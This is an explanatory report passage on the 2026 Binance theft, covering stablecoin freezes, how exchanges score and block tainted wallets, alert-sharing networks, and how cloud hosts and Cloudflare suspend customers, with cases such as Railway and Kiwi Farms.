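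Working out whether a theft was happening took much of the hour, because exchanges routinely move huge sums between their own wallets. The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that Tom McLouth, an analyst at Chainalysis, told a panel that his team received an automated alert within the first hour, but that the transfers could have been Binance's own. A person had to decide to label the money as suspected stolen funds. At Binance, the security and wallet teams could act without an executive's approval, which must have saved some time.

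### What the thieves took and kept

TRM Labs valued the stolen assets, which were spread across ten blockchains, at $6.36 billion at the time of the theft. Four stablecoin issuers froze $2.67 billion, or 42% of that total. The table combines TRM's figures with figures for individual tokens from Crypto Valley Journal, IBTimes UK, The Block and Tom's Hardware's *Suspected North Korean hackers steal $5.6 billion in crypto*.

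| | Taken | Frozen at first | Left with the thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | about $2.2 billion | about $1.57 billion | Little; they had exchanged or lent out the rest |
| USDC | at least $823 million | more than $800 million | Little |
| RLUSD and USD1 (smaller stablecoins) | at least $115 million | about $115 million | Little |
| Ether | 200,630 on Ethereum, plus small amounts elsewhere | 8,426 on Arbitrum | more than 420,000 |
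| Bitcoin | 18,270 | none | 18,270 |
| XRP | $296 million | none | about $226 million on 6 November |
| All assets, by TRM's count | $6.36 billion | about $2.7 billion | about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, plus other tokens |

The thieves ended up with more than twice as much ether as they had taken from Binance's wallets on Ethereum, because they exchanged tokens that an issuer could freeze for ether, which has no issuer. By the time of the first freezes, they had converted about $786 million in stablecoins into ether and TRX, the Tron blockchain's own currency.

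The threat of a freeze cost the thieves money even on the USDT they managed to exchange, because they accepted poor prices to move quickly. In the largest set of exchanges they gave up 434 million USDT for 160,451 ether, or about $2,700 each, when ether was trading at a little over $2,200. Elliptic, a third tracing firm, estimates that they accepted 12 to 26% less than the market price. On $434 million, that is a loss of $52 million to $113 million.

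The thieves used another wallet to deposit 59.9 million USDT as security at Aave, an automated lending service, and borrow ether worth about $44 million against it. They never had to repay the loan. The USDT is now in a pool shared with Aave's other users, so freezing the pool would lock up those users' money as well.

If Tether, Circle and the other issuers had frozen every stolen stablecoin the moment it left Binance, they would have stopped the $786 million too, bringing the total frozen to roughly $3.5 billion, or about 54% of the loot. The thieves would still have kept the rest, which was mostly bitcoin, ether and other currencies that no issuer controls.

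### Reconciling the totals

Binance later said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, or 45% of the $6.34 billion it says it lost. Part of the gap between this figure and TRM's $2.67 billion is the ether and other tokens frozen on Arbitrum, worth around $30 million, which bring TRM's total to $2.7 billion.

Additional USDC probably explains most of the remaining $150 million. Subtracting the other three issuers' freezes from TRM's $2.67 billion leaves just under $1 billion for Circle. In late November the US Justice Department filed a claim to more than $1.1 billion in USDC, which it described as stolen and laundered funds from the theft, according to the announcement reproduced in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. So Circle seems to have kept freezing funds after the first day, perhaps including loot converted into USDC. The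 word "intercepted" suggests that Binance's total also includes funds that exchanges or other companies stopped.

The Justice Department's total is higher still, at more than $2.9 billion "from multiple sources". It covers freezing, seizing and returning funds, and mostly concerns the same money as Binance's figure, so the two can't be added together.

Estimates of what the thieves still hold vary more. Elliptic puts the theft higher, at $6.43 billion across eleven blockchains. On 6 November it found $3.11 billion in addresses linked to the attack. With another $2.85 billion frozen, $470 million remains unexplained. Falling prices, money already cashed out or both could account for the gap. By 20 November the linked addresses held about $2.35 billion, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. Elliptic nevertheless believed the hackers still controlled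 most of the assets, and saw little evidence that anyone had converted them into ordinary money.

In those weeks the thieves mostly made the money harder to follow. They converted much of it into bitcoin, partly through THORChain, a network that exchanges currencies between blockchains without a company in the middle. At least $247 million went through CoinJoin, a technique that merges many people's bitcoin payments into one transaction. By 20 November Elliptic's investigation covered more than 27,000 wallets and around 90,000 transactions. The scale led some people to suspect that AI agents were doing the laundering, though ordinary scripts can produce tens of thousands of transfers. The process was clearly automated, but Elliptic rejected the idea, at least on the evidence it had, because nothing showed an AI agent making decisions.

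### The ether frozen on Arbitrum

Some ether turned out to be freezable. The Arbitrum network has a twelve-member Security Council, elected by holders of its token, ARB. In an emergency, nine members can change the network's software without waiting for a vote. After the Binance theft, the council froze 74.6 million ARB and the 8,426 ether.

The council had done this once before in 2026. After a $292 million theft in April from KelpDAO, a service for investing ether, it froze 30,766 ether, worth roughly $70 million at the time. BeInCrypto's *KelpDAO Attacker Launders 75,700 ETH Into Bitcoin in Day-and-a-Half Sprint* reports that the thief then rushed to exchange almost all of another 75,700 ether, worth about $175 million, for bitcoin. BeInCrypto attributes the rush to the freeze, which is plausible, although the thief already had reason to hurry because the ether was traceable.

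The KelpDAO thief had left more than a quarter of this ether where the council could freeze it, while the Binance thieves left about 2% of theirs. They may have learned from the earlier case, or they may have found most of Binance's ether on Ethereum itself, where no such council exists. The Arbitrum freeze is a useful precedent for networks with similar emergency powers, but it does little about ether held elsewhere.

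### Why Circle acted this time

Circle announced its freeze three minutes after Binance's first public statement, while still describing the event as a "potential exploit". No court had ordered the freeze, so the only remaining basis for it under Allaire's stated policy was direction by law enforcement.

There is some evidence for this. A Secret Service official said in the Justice Department's announcement that investigators had worked "to identify and freeze stolen funds within minutes of the hack". If a Secret Service agent called Circle that evening, the company followed its policy, and the difference from April was that someone in authority asked in time. But the official was speaking weeks later, in a press release praising his agency's work, and he did not name Circle or describe a request. World Liberty Financial, which issues the smaller stablecoin USD1, explained its own freeze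 differently. Its spokesman told Reuters that an alert based on ledger data had prompted it, according to CNA's *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets*.

Sanctions law could have given Circle another reason to act, since North Korea was apparently involved. It is less likely to have been the main reason, because the tracing firms and the FBI publicly named North Korea only after Circle had acted.

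Waiting was also riskier for Circle than it had been in April, because a second failure to act, involving nearly four times as much USDC, would have strengthened the Drift lawsuit and added to ZachXBT's tally. Binance is a far more important business partner to Circle than Drift was, having agreed in December 2024 to promote USDC to its customers.

The most likely explanation is that officials asked quickly and Circle, by then, badly wanted to agree. If so, we can learn less about Circle's policy from the case than its critics might hope. A smaller victim without a war room or a direct contact at the Secret Service might still wait six hours and get no freeze.

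### From freeze to return

Tether's and Circle's policies diverged again once the money was frozen. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the funds that the two issuers had frozen. Circle and Binance consented to the restraint of the USDC, and on 23 November the government began a civil case to forfeit it. The USDC will stay where it is until the court hearing that case, or another court, decides who gets it.

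Binance has also gone to court in Abu Dhabi, where it has its main regulator, and obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unknown thieves. Such an order can't stop someone with a secret key from sending bitcoin, so it works mainly through companies. Exchanges and issuers can check an attached list of about 26,000 addresses, which is updated as the money moves. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), some issuers and exchanges require formal legal authority before they will release frozen assets, and the orders are meant to supply it.

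A related order requires 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep their freezes in place. The court made clear that it was not accusing them of wrongdoing. Tether, which is not among the 18, told Reuters that it would work directly with Binance to reissue the tokens, "in consultation with the relevant authorities". This arrangement could return about $1.5 billion to Binance sooner than the USDC is returned, with less outside scrutiny of who else might have a claim to the money.

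By 13 November Binance had replaced all its customers' affected assets from its own resources, so the frozen money would now cover Binance's loss. As of late November, nobody had published a comprehensive figure for how much had been recovered. The Abu Dhabi court was due to consider on 1 December whether to continue its order against the 18 companies, and on what terms.

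## How exchanges find and block flagged wallets

A thief who has converted stolen funds into bitcoin or ether usually needs an exchange to turn the coins into ordinary money, and the exchange can lock the account that receives the deposit. Many offenders accept that risk. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) followed the bitcoin of 43 people and companies on the US sanctions list. About half kept moving funds through their sanctioned addresses. They preferred exchanges to mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where each came from.

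To block such a deposit, the exchange has to know who is behind the sending address, which the ledger doesn't show. Exchanges buy much of this information from analytics firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs.

### From an address to a name

An analytics firm starts by working out which addresses have the same owner. On Bitcoin, one payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the secret key to each, so analysts assume that one person or company owns all the addresses. CoinJoin, which the Binance thieves used, makes this assumption false by merging strangers' payments into one.

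On Ethereum and Tron, analysts rely more on how exchanges handle deposits. An exchange typically gives each customer a separate deposit address and regularly moves the contents into a few large wallets. Anyone who recognises a large wallet can find the deposit addresses that send funds to it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) used this pattern in *The Coin Laundry*, an investigation published in November 2025. Its reporters followed USDT into more than 35,000 deposit addresses at Binance and OKX, and from there into the exchanges' own wallets.

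Once addresses have been grouped, identifying the owner of one can put a name to the whole group. The name may come from a sanctions list, a victim's report or the owner's own documents. ICIJ took addresses of Huione Group, a Cambodian financial firm that criminal gangs used for laundering, from one of Huione's quarterly reports. The public label collections that Zola and colleagues used attach almost 400 names to more than 38 million bitcoin addresses, or about 95,000 addresses per name, so one mistake can mislabel many addresses. Companies that work together can also disagree about who owns a wallet. Chainalysis and TRM Labs concluded that a wallet which had moved more than a billion USDT belonged to Huione. ICIJ reported that Tether, a partner of both firms, appeared to doubt this, and that both firms stood by their finding.

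### From a name to a score

The firm then scores other addresses by their links to the flagged ones. An address has direct exposure if it received money straight from a flagged address, and indirect exposure if the money passed through other addresses on the way. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) describes a case in which someone withdrew about 90 USDT from Tornado Cash at 04:44, sent most of it through two intermediate wallets and deposited it at Binance at 05:10. An exchange that checked only whether the last sender was flagged would probably have missed the link to Tornado Cash.

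However, the firm can't treat every connection as guilt when it scores a wallet. Juvinski and colleagues point out that beyond three steps, a growing share of all active wallets has a link to some illicit one. The firm therefore needs a rule for how much taint each payment carries onward. The ledger can't supply one, because it records balances and payments but not which dollars in a mixed balance were stolen.

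Suppose a shopkeeper's address receives $900 from honest customers and then $100 that a thief stole. She sends $500 to her account at an exchange. Later she pays the other $500 to a supplier, who deposits it at the same exchange. The exchange holds any deposit that is at least 15% tainted.

- Under the "poison" rule, any stolen money taints the entire balance. Both deposits are fully tainted.
- Under the proportional rule, each payment carries the same share of stolen money as the balance it came from, which is 10%. Each deposit contains $50 of tainted money.
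- Under the first-in-first-out rule, money leaves in the order it arrived. The shopkeeper's $500 comes from the honest $900, so it is clean. The supplier receives the remaining $400 of honest money and the $100 that the thief stole.

| Rule | Tainted part of the shopkeeper's $500 | Tainted part of the supplier's $500 | Whose deposit the exchange holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | $500 | $500 | Both |
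| Proportional | $50 | $50 | Neither |
| First in, first out | $0 | $100 | The supplier's |
| First in, first out, if the thief had paid first | $100 | $0 | The shopkeeper's |

Under the poison rule, a $100 theft taints $1,000, and the amount grows with every further payment into someone else's balance. The other rules keep the total at $100, but a launderer can exploit them. If he mixes in enough clean money, a proportional score falls below any threshold the exchange sets. Under first-in-first-out, he can put clean money into an address before the stolen money and send the exchange only that first amount, which counts as clean. Juvinski and colleagues note that the analytics firms' methods are proprietary, so the shopkeeper might never learn which rule led to the hold.

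Scores also change after a payment. TRM Labs' *Crypto crime* estimates that illicit wallets received $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024, and attributes part of the rise to the firm detecting activity it had previously missed. A deposit that looked clean in March can therefore look tainted in June, after the customer may have spent it.

Exchanges can use the narrower measures to look good. In November 2025 Binance stated, citing Chainalysis data, that only 0.007% of its June transaction volume was directly linked to illicit wallets. Chainalysis replied that it hadn't done the analysis and that Binance had omitted some kinds of crime, including hacks. A figure for direct exposure also leaves out anyone who used an intermediate wallet, as the Tornado Cash user above did.

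### What the exchange does with the score

If the score is low, the exchange credits the deposit to the customer. If it is high, the software raises an alert, and the exchange can hold the deposit, lock the account, ask for documents about the source of the money, or report the matter to the authorities. Tigran Gambaryan, then an investigator at Binance, told Fortune (2022) that the company had "risk scoring for everything you can think of" and used Chainalysis software to monitor transactions after they happened.

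Compliance staff often have very little time to decide how to handle an alert. A former analyst at OKX told ICIJ that her employer expected staff to process each alert within a few minutes, and that they made many mistakes. Alessio Della Santa, who worked on compliance at Binance until September 2024, said he investigated cases worth $2 or $3 while more serious ones waited. He also said that staff couldn't see customers' home addresses, and that accounts with apparent criminal links stayed active as a result.

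Identity documents don't help much when a criminal has opened the account in someone else's name. One Binance customer file, which law enforcement in Minnesota shared with ICIJ, named a 24-year-old woman from a rural village in Myanmar. The account moved $2 million in USDT in nine months, and the file had no information on where the money came from.

An exchange can also suspect an account and leave it open. Carrissa Weber, a Canadian job-seeker, lost more than $25,000 to a fake employer that first contacted her in March 2025. The wallets she paid sent most of their funds to two OKX accounts. OKX told ICIJ that it had already put these accounts under "enhanced monitoring" in November 2024, so better tracing would not have helped Weber. OKX froze the accounts in October 2025, about two months after ICIJ had asked about them.

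### Why most alerts can be wrong

Illicit addresses are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, which makes OKX's hesitation easier to understand. If 100 out of 100,000 addresses are illicit, a detector that catches 95% of illicit addresses and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will flag 95 illicit addresses and 999 innocent ones, so 91% of its alerts will be wrong.

In general, the share of alerts that are right is

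$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of addresses that are illicit, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching every illicit address would barely help, since 91% of alerts would still be wrong. Cutting false alarms helps much more. If f fell from 1% to about 0.1%, half of the alerts would be right.

These numbers are illustrative, but Juvinski and colleagues cite an estimate that the rule-based systems common in traditional finance have false positive rates above 95%, presumably meaning that more than 95% of their alerts are wrong. They wanted to see whether machine learning could do better on stablecoins. They identified 363,887 addresses as malicious or suspicious, or about 1 in 151 of the 55 million Ethereum addresses that had sent or received USDT or USDC by August 2025.

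They then selected 16,433 wallets of three types. "Cybercrime" wallets belonged to hackers and scammers, "blocklisted" ones were under sanctions or an issuer's freeze, and "normal" ones had no flag from Chainalysis, TRM Labs or Crystal Intelligence. For each wallet they computed 68 features, such as the number of large transfers or of indirect links to flagged wallets. They trained several models on 80% of the wallets and tested them on the remaining 3,287. The best model, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, did very well:

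| Wallet type | Share of the model's labels that were right | Share of such wallets it found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.3% | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Blocklisted | 95.8% | 94.4% |

But just over half of these wallets were illicit, while among real addresses the share is below 1%. We need the false-alarm rate to estimate how many alerts would be wrong in practice, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The table implies that the model wrongly flagged none of the roughly 1,600 normal wallets in the test, but Juvinski and colleagues elsewhere analyse nine of them that it did wrongly flag.

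Nine false alarms in a sample of 1,600 would be a rate of about 0.56%. At the real share of 1 in 151, about 46% of alerts would be wrong. With zero false alarms in the sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%, at which 22% of alerts would be wrong. Either result would be a big improvement on 9 in 10 alerts being wrong.

Exchanges will probably see lower accuracy than that, because the test was easier than their work. Juvinski and colleagues removed normal wallets within two to three steps of a known illicit one. This helps keep undetected accomplices out of the normal group, but it also removes people like the shopkeeper, who are the hardest to judge. And if an illicit wallet escaped all three analytics firms and the distance filter, the test counted it as normal, so if the model missed it too, the test scored that as correct. Juvinski and colleagues acknowledge both limits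 and caution against expecting such accuracy in real use.

Another problem is that the features cover each wallet's whole history up to August 2025, including the time after a blocklisted wallet was frozen. The model may have partly learned to recognize wallets that can no longer send tokens, which wouldn't help an exchange catch them before they are frozen.

When Juvinski and colleagues removed the features that measure contact with flagged wallets, the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.978 to 0.968. A wallet's behaviour therefore seems to be quite informative even before anyone has flagged the wallets it deals with. The nine false alarms were all arbitrage bots, programs that profit from price differences between markets and move large sums quickly. Honest AI agents with their own wallets might set off the same alarms.

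### Sharing alerts between companies

Exchanges can get better alerts by sharing what investigators already know. TRM Labs runs a system for this called Beacon Network. The founding members that TRM Labs (2025) lists include Coinbase, Binance, Kraken, OKX, PayPal and Stripe. Police in at least eleven countries can flag addresses, and so can paying members and security researchers such as ZachXBT. The procedure, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Beacon Network Participation Agreement*, has four steps:

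1. A vetted investigator flags an address.
2. TRM's software labels the address and automatically follows the money to later ones.
3. When the money reaches a member, the software alerts both the member and the investigator.
4. The member makes "good-faith efforts" to hold the money for up to seven days, so that police can take legal action.

The hold is voluntary, and a member may consider who flagged the address and what crime they suspect before deciding. The member also bears much of the legal risk. TRM accepts no liability for errors in the data, and a member that harms someone by acting on an alert must cover TRM's losses as well. A cautious exchange might reasonably act on a flag from the police but ignore one from a private researcher.

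Seven days is also short, since even the court order after the Binance theft took two weeks.

Beacon's published results are small, and all of them come from TRM Labs. *What is Beacon Network?* describes one case in which exchanges helped freeze $1.5 million and another in which investigators located $800,000 for return to victims. *2025 TRM Wrapped* gives a total of $50 million in assets "disrupted" in 2025, a word that could cover anything from a brief hold to a seizure. Beacon launched publicly in late August 2025. If illicit wallets received money at an even pace, $50 million is less than 0.1% of what TRM estimates they took in over the rest of the year. Much of that money never reached a Beacon member, so the percentage reflects the network's scale more than how well its alerts work.

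The T3 Financial Crime Unit reported larger sums because it included an issuer that could freeze tokens. Tether, the Tron network and TRM Labs founded it in September 2024. TRM traced the money, Tron contributed its view of the network, and Tether froze the tokens. TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting*, a press release from May 2026, claims more than $450 million in frozen assets and cooperation with authorities in 23 jurisdictions. It also says that in some account takeovers and violent crimes, T3 froze assets within 24 hours at the request of police. T3's total is roughly a tenth of what Tether said it had frozen overall by that spring.

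The press release also states that T3 intercepted 43.9% more in 2025 than in 2024. T3 existed for only about four months of 2024, so if the comparison covers only its own work, its monthly pace fell by about half. TRM's year-end review lists $330 million frozen by T3 under "2025 by the numbers", but this is probably a running total. If T3 had frozen that much in 2025 alone, the growth rate would imply another $229 million in 2024, and the sum would exceed the $450 million T3 claimed five months later.

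Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the partnership, that T3 shut down in late August 2026 amid slow responses and poor coordination. That account is hard to reconcile with the 24-hour freezes, though T3 may have been quick in emergencies and slow otherwise. On 12 November, Tether and Tron started a successor with Chainalysis. They announced no target for how quickly it would act and no schedule for publishing results.

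### The Bybit ether and the Huione dollars

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They swapped much of the stolen ether for bitcoin through THORChain, as the Binance thieves did later. ICIJ asked ChainArgos, a tracing firm, to examine five Binance deposit addresses that received most of their funds from THORChain. These addresses received more than $900 million in ether during the ten days when the stolen ether was passing through THORChain.

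Some news reports claimed more than ICIJ did. The Asia Business Daily's headline, *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*, implies that the whole sum was the hackers' money. But ChainArgos traced ether from the suspected launderers to the Binance accounts only in some cases, and ICIJ found no evidence that the launderers controlled those accounts. Experts told ICIJ that the ether had probably changed owners inside THORChain. THORChain likewise described the account holders as traders who couldn't see where their coins came from.

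If that is right, the case is a harder version of the shopkeeper's. The traders gave up bitcoin for the ether, so they may have been innocent buyers, and the hackers already had the bitcoin. A hold at Binance would have frozen the traders' money and recovered nothing directly from the hackers. It could still have hurt the hackers, because traders who can't sell stolen ether at a large exchange will pay less for it or stop buying.

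Jonathan Reiter, the head of ChainArgos, said that even a bad screening tool would have spotted the inflow. He is probably right that Binance should have noticed it, since $90 million a day was reaching five addresses from a service that launderers were openly using. The exchange could have asked the traders for an explanation before letting them withdraw. But John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money as clean once it has gone through a currency swap.

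The Huione payments are stronger evidence against the exchanges because the money went from known Huione addresses to customers' deposit addresses with no swap in between. Binance accounts received at least $408 million in USDT this way between July 2024 and July 2025. OKX accounts received at least $226 million in five months, including more than $161 million after the US Treasury named Huione a "primary money laundering concern" in May 2025. A simple check for direct exposure should have flagged all of those later deposits.

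When asked about Huione and a Russian laundering network, Binance replied that the technology does not allow it to block incoming deposits. News reports have wrongly presented this as its answer about the Bybit money. ICIJ reports that Binance didn't directly answer questions about the $900 million.

The reply is technically correct, because anyone can send tokens to any address without the recipient's consent. But the customer can't use the money until Binance credits it to an account in its own records. Gambaryan told Fortune in 2022 that an exchange controls only what it does after a deposit arrives. A Binance spokesperson, responding to the same findings about Huione, told DL News that the company can restrict accounts and freeze funds.

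Binance gave ICIJ no details, so whether it did either with the Huione money is unknown. The $408 million is therefore the amount that reached customers' deposit addresses, and some of it may never have left the exchange. OKX eventually paused all dealings between its wallets and Huione, after the Treasury finalised its measures against the firm on 14 October 2025 and after ICIJ had sent its questions.

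## How hosts and Cloudflare drop a customer

An exchange can lock stolen money only once the money arrives. A company that supplies servers, protection against attacks or a domain name has more continuous control, because its customer needs the service every minute. The effect of cutting off a customer depends on which of these services the company supplies.

### What refusal does at each layer

In 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, listed eleven kinds of company that together bring a web page to a reader's screen, and pointed out that any of them could regulate what appears there. Three of them matter most for cut-offs.

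A host has the most direct power, because suspending an account stops the customer's programs and usually locks him out of the data stored there. He can start again at another host if he has a recent copy elsewhere, but otherwise he has to wait until the host lets him back in.

When a shielding service drops a site, the site keeps running but becomes slower and easier to attack. Attackers usually use a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site with traffic until it fails. Prince wrote that such attacks had grown so large that anyone who upset people and lacked a network like Cloudflare's would go offline. The cut-off therefore takes a site down only if someone else then attacks it, and such attacks are illegal in most countries. Some of the first people to ask Cloudflare to drop the Daily Stormer were hackers who wanted its protection removed so that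 they could attack the site.

Cloudflare can also show a block page in place of a site, as it did with Kiwi Farms. But this works only on traffic that passes through its network, so the owner can get around it by moving the site off Cloudflare.

A registrar sells and manages domain names. If it suspends a name, the server keeps running, but visitors who type that name no longer reach it. The registrar can only suspend the whole name, not a single page, and the owner can often transfer the name to another registrar if there is time. *No Easy Way Out*, a 2023 study of Kiwi Farms, mentions an earlier episode in which the forum had 14 days to find another registrar, and records no significant disruption from it. The forum's only significant disruption before 2022 lasted 19 days in 2017, when the owner took the site down himself because people were harassing his family.

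### From an abuse report to lost data

Suppose a customer's AWS server starts probing other companies' systems for weaknesses on 1 March. The AWS customer agreement of June 2026 and the separate acceptable use policy would apply roughly as follows.

1. **Signal.** One of the companies files an abuse report, or an automated system notices the traffic.
2. **Check.** AWS compares the activity with its acceptable use policy, which fits on a page. AWS prohibits violating the security of any network or computer, along with fraud, spam and incitement to violence. It may investigate any suspected violation. It may also consider whether the customer is able and willing to comply, so a company with a working abuse team has a better chance of keeping its account than an anonymous user does.
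3. **Suspension.** AWS can use its power to suspend customers who pose a security risk, for all or part of the account. Its notice can arrive at the moment the server stops.
4. **Remedy.** The customer has 30 days to fix the problem. He still owes any fees that AWS bills him for this period.
5. **Termination.** If he has not fixed it by 31 March, AWS can end the contract immediately. If the problem can't be fixed at all, AWS doesn't have to wait.

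The agreement sets no deletion date for this customer's data. AWS promises to leave a departing customer's data in place for 30 days, and to let him retrieve it if he has paid his bills. The promise doesn't apply when AWS terminates for cause or to comply with a government request, which are also the cases where customers get the least warning. If AWS had instead given this customer notice on 1 March without a reason, he would have kept his service until 31 March and his data until 30 April.

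AWS requires its customers to suspend any of their own users as soon as they learn that the user has broken the rules. A small hosting company that rents from AWS therefore has to cut off such users itself. If it doesn't, AWS can suspend the hosting company.

Cloudflare also hosts content, in products separate from its shielding service. It reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 258,592 reports of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) on its hosting products. It resolved 89% of them automatically, with a median time of less than an hour. For all types of hosting reports handled without automation, the median was 154 hours (more than six days), partly because that figure includes the time customers get to respond. Cloudflare also used automation to end storage service for 59,843 accounts it had linked to copyright abuse. A staff of ordinary size couldn't review that many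 accounts one by one, so Cloudflare can act this quickly only by leaving people out of most decisions.

### Railway: minutes to restore, hours to recover

On the evening of 19 May 2026, Google suspended the account of a legitimate company, Railway, in an automated action of this kind. Railway, which has about three million users, lets developers run websites, databases and other programs without managing servers. It rented part of its computing power from Google Cloud.

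The most detailed account is Railway's own *Incident Report*. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that Google applied the suspension incorrectly, as part of an automated action against many accounts, and contacted no customers beforehand. All times are UTC.

- **22:10.** Railway's monitoring detects failures. A minute later users can't log in.
- **22:19.** Engineers find that Google has suspended the account.
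- **22:22.** Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google.
- **22:29.** Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off and the disks stay inaccessible.
- **22:35.** Programs that Railway runs outside Google start to become unreachable.
- **23:54.** All disks are back, but the network is still down.
- **01:38.** Railway can serve visitors again.
- **04:00.** The dashboard, logins and programming interface all work.
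- **06:14.** Railway treats the outage as over and moves to monitoring.

Khanduri and De Arkland say the suspension began at 22:20, which can't be right if their engineers had already found it at 22:19. It probably began at about 22:10, so Google took around 19 minutes to reverse it, not the nine that some news reports give. The outage lasted another seven and three-quarter hours.

After the account was restored, disks, machines and networking still had to be recovered separately. Railway then had to work through a queue of delayed jobs slowly to avoid overloading its systems. So many requests were retried that GitHub, a site where developers store code, limited Railway's connections, which blocked some logins again.

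The suspension also affected programs that Google didn't host. Railway ran some on its own machines and some at AWS, and these kept running normally. But the system that Railway's network used to find each program was at Google. The network kept a temporary copy of that information, and as the copy expired, visitors got error messages when they tried to reach the programs. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this design and say that Railway will keep Google only as a backup.

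It is less clear why Google's system picked Railway. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, especially cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn coins using computing power they often haven't paid for. Railway runs code for millions of strangers, so some of them may have been mining, or its normal traffic may have looked like mining. TechRadar also reports that Google had warned affected users, which contradicts what Railway has said. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) appeared.

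Railway reportedly pays Google at least $10 million a year. That didn't protect it from the sweep, but having an account manager to call probably helped it get its account back in minutes. Railway's users had no such contact at Google. With the dashboard down, they couldn't retrieve their backups, according to InfoQ, and one business made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

### Cloudflare's rules for hosting and shielding

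Cloudflare's stated policy is not to cut off a whole platform automatically because of one bad user. *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, by Prince and Starzak (31 August 2022), gives the example of a shopping platform with millions of customers, one of whom breaks the rules. It also sets out different rules for three groups of services.

Cloudflare may remove content it hosts if that content is illegal or harmful or violates others' rights, including malware and private personal information. It tries to remove as little as possible.

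Prince and Starzak rejected voluntary termination for security services, including the shielding service. Cloudflare would still drop sanctioned customers and some content illegal in the United States, and it would follow valid legal orders. Otherwise it would protect even sites it found repugnant. They compared dropping such sites to a fire department letting the houses of immoral people burn. They also objected because, after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications.

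Cloudflare set an even stricter standard for intervening in core services, such as the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. It generally contests even court orders to block access through these services, because a block would apply worldwide.

*Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (Cloudflare, 2019) counted hosting among the basic services that companies should provide regardless of content. By 2022, Cloudflare had partly changed its position and accepted a duty to police what it hosted itself. Treating hosting differently from shielding makes sense technically, because a host can delete one page, while a shielding service can only withdraw protection from the entire site.

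The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, criticises this as a "pass-through" defence and contrasts it with the explicit prohibitions at AWS. AWS is mainly a host, but it applies one acceptable use policy to all its services, including protection against DDoS attacks. Cloudflare could do the same, so it is choosing to treat hosting and shielding differently.

The policy was three days old when Cloudflare made an exception on 3 September and blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Cloudflare said that escalating threats on the site had become an emergency, that police were responding too slowly, and that its policory had not changed. It denied acting because of a pressure campaign that had begun about two weeks earlier, but said the campaign had made the site's users more aggressive. The campaign therefore contributed to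 the decision at least indirectly.

In December 2022, Alissa Starzak's *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* restated the policy and listed the grounds on which Cloudflare might end even its security services, most of them legal duties. She wrote that the three sites Cloudflare had voluntarily cut off had all inspired physical harm, and that neither the police nor any better-placed company had dealt with that harm effectively. This description is the closest Cloudflare has come to a test for emergencies, but she offered it to explain past cases, not to set a rule for later ones.

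Technical abuse was another ground on her list. Cloudflare usually responds to phishing and malware with a warning page, but it may drop a customer who spreads them deliberately. In the second half of 2025 it took more than 430,000 actions against technical abuse on sites it didn't host. A program that attacks other computers would count as technical abuse, which Cloudflare acts against routinely and with far less hesitation.

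Cloudflare reports no voluntary terminations for 2025. That category covers only rare decisions like the one on Kiwi Farms. It excludes the 59,843 storage accounts, and the 2,812 domains that Cloudflare dropped that year over child sexual abuse material. The company's contract lets it end service without cause, so its restraint is a policy that a future chief executive could abandon.

### Four websites

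Of the four websites in the best-known cut-offs, AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Cloudflare shielded the other three but did not host them.

| | Who acted | Stated reason | From demand to action | Time offline | Where the site went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | GoDaddy, Google and Zoho, then Cloudflare | Cloudflare: the site claimed that the company secretly supported it | A few days | Brief, according to Cloudflare | The dark web, then a competitor of Cloudflare |
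| 8chan, 2019 | Cloudflare | "Lawlessness" that had led to deaths | About a day after the El Paso shooting | About three months, partly by the owner's choice | Other suppliers, under the name 8kun |
| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Posts inciting violence, which Parler had failed to control | About four days after the attack on the US Capitol | About five weeks | A smaller host |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare | Immediate threat to human life | About two weeks after the campaign began | On and off for several weeks | A Russian domain, then other networks |

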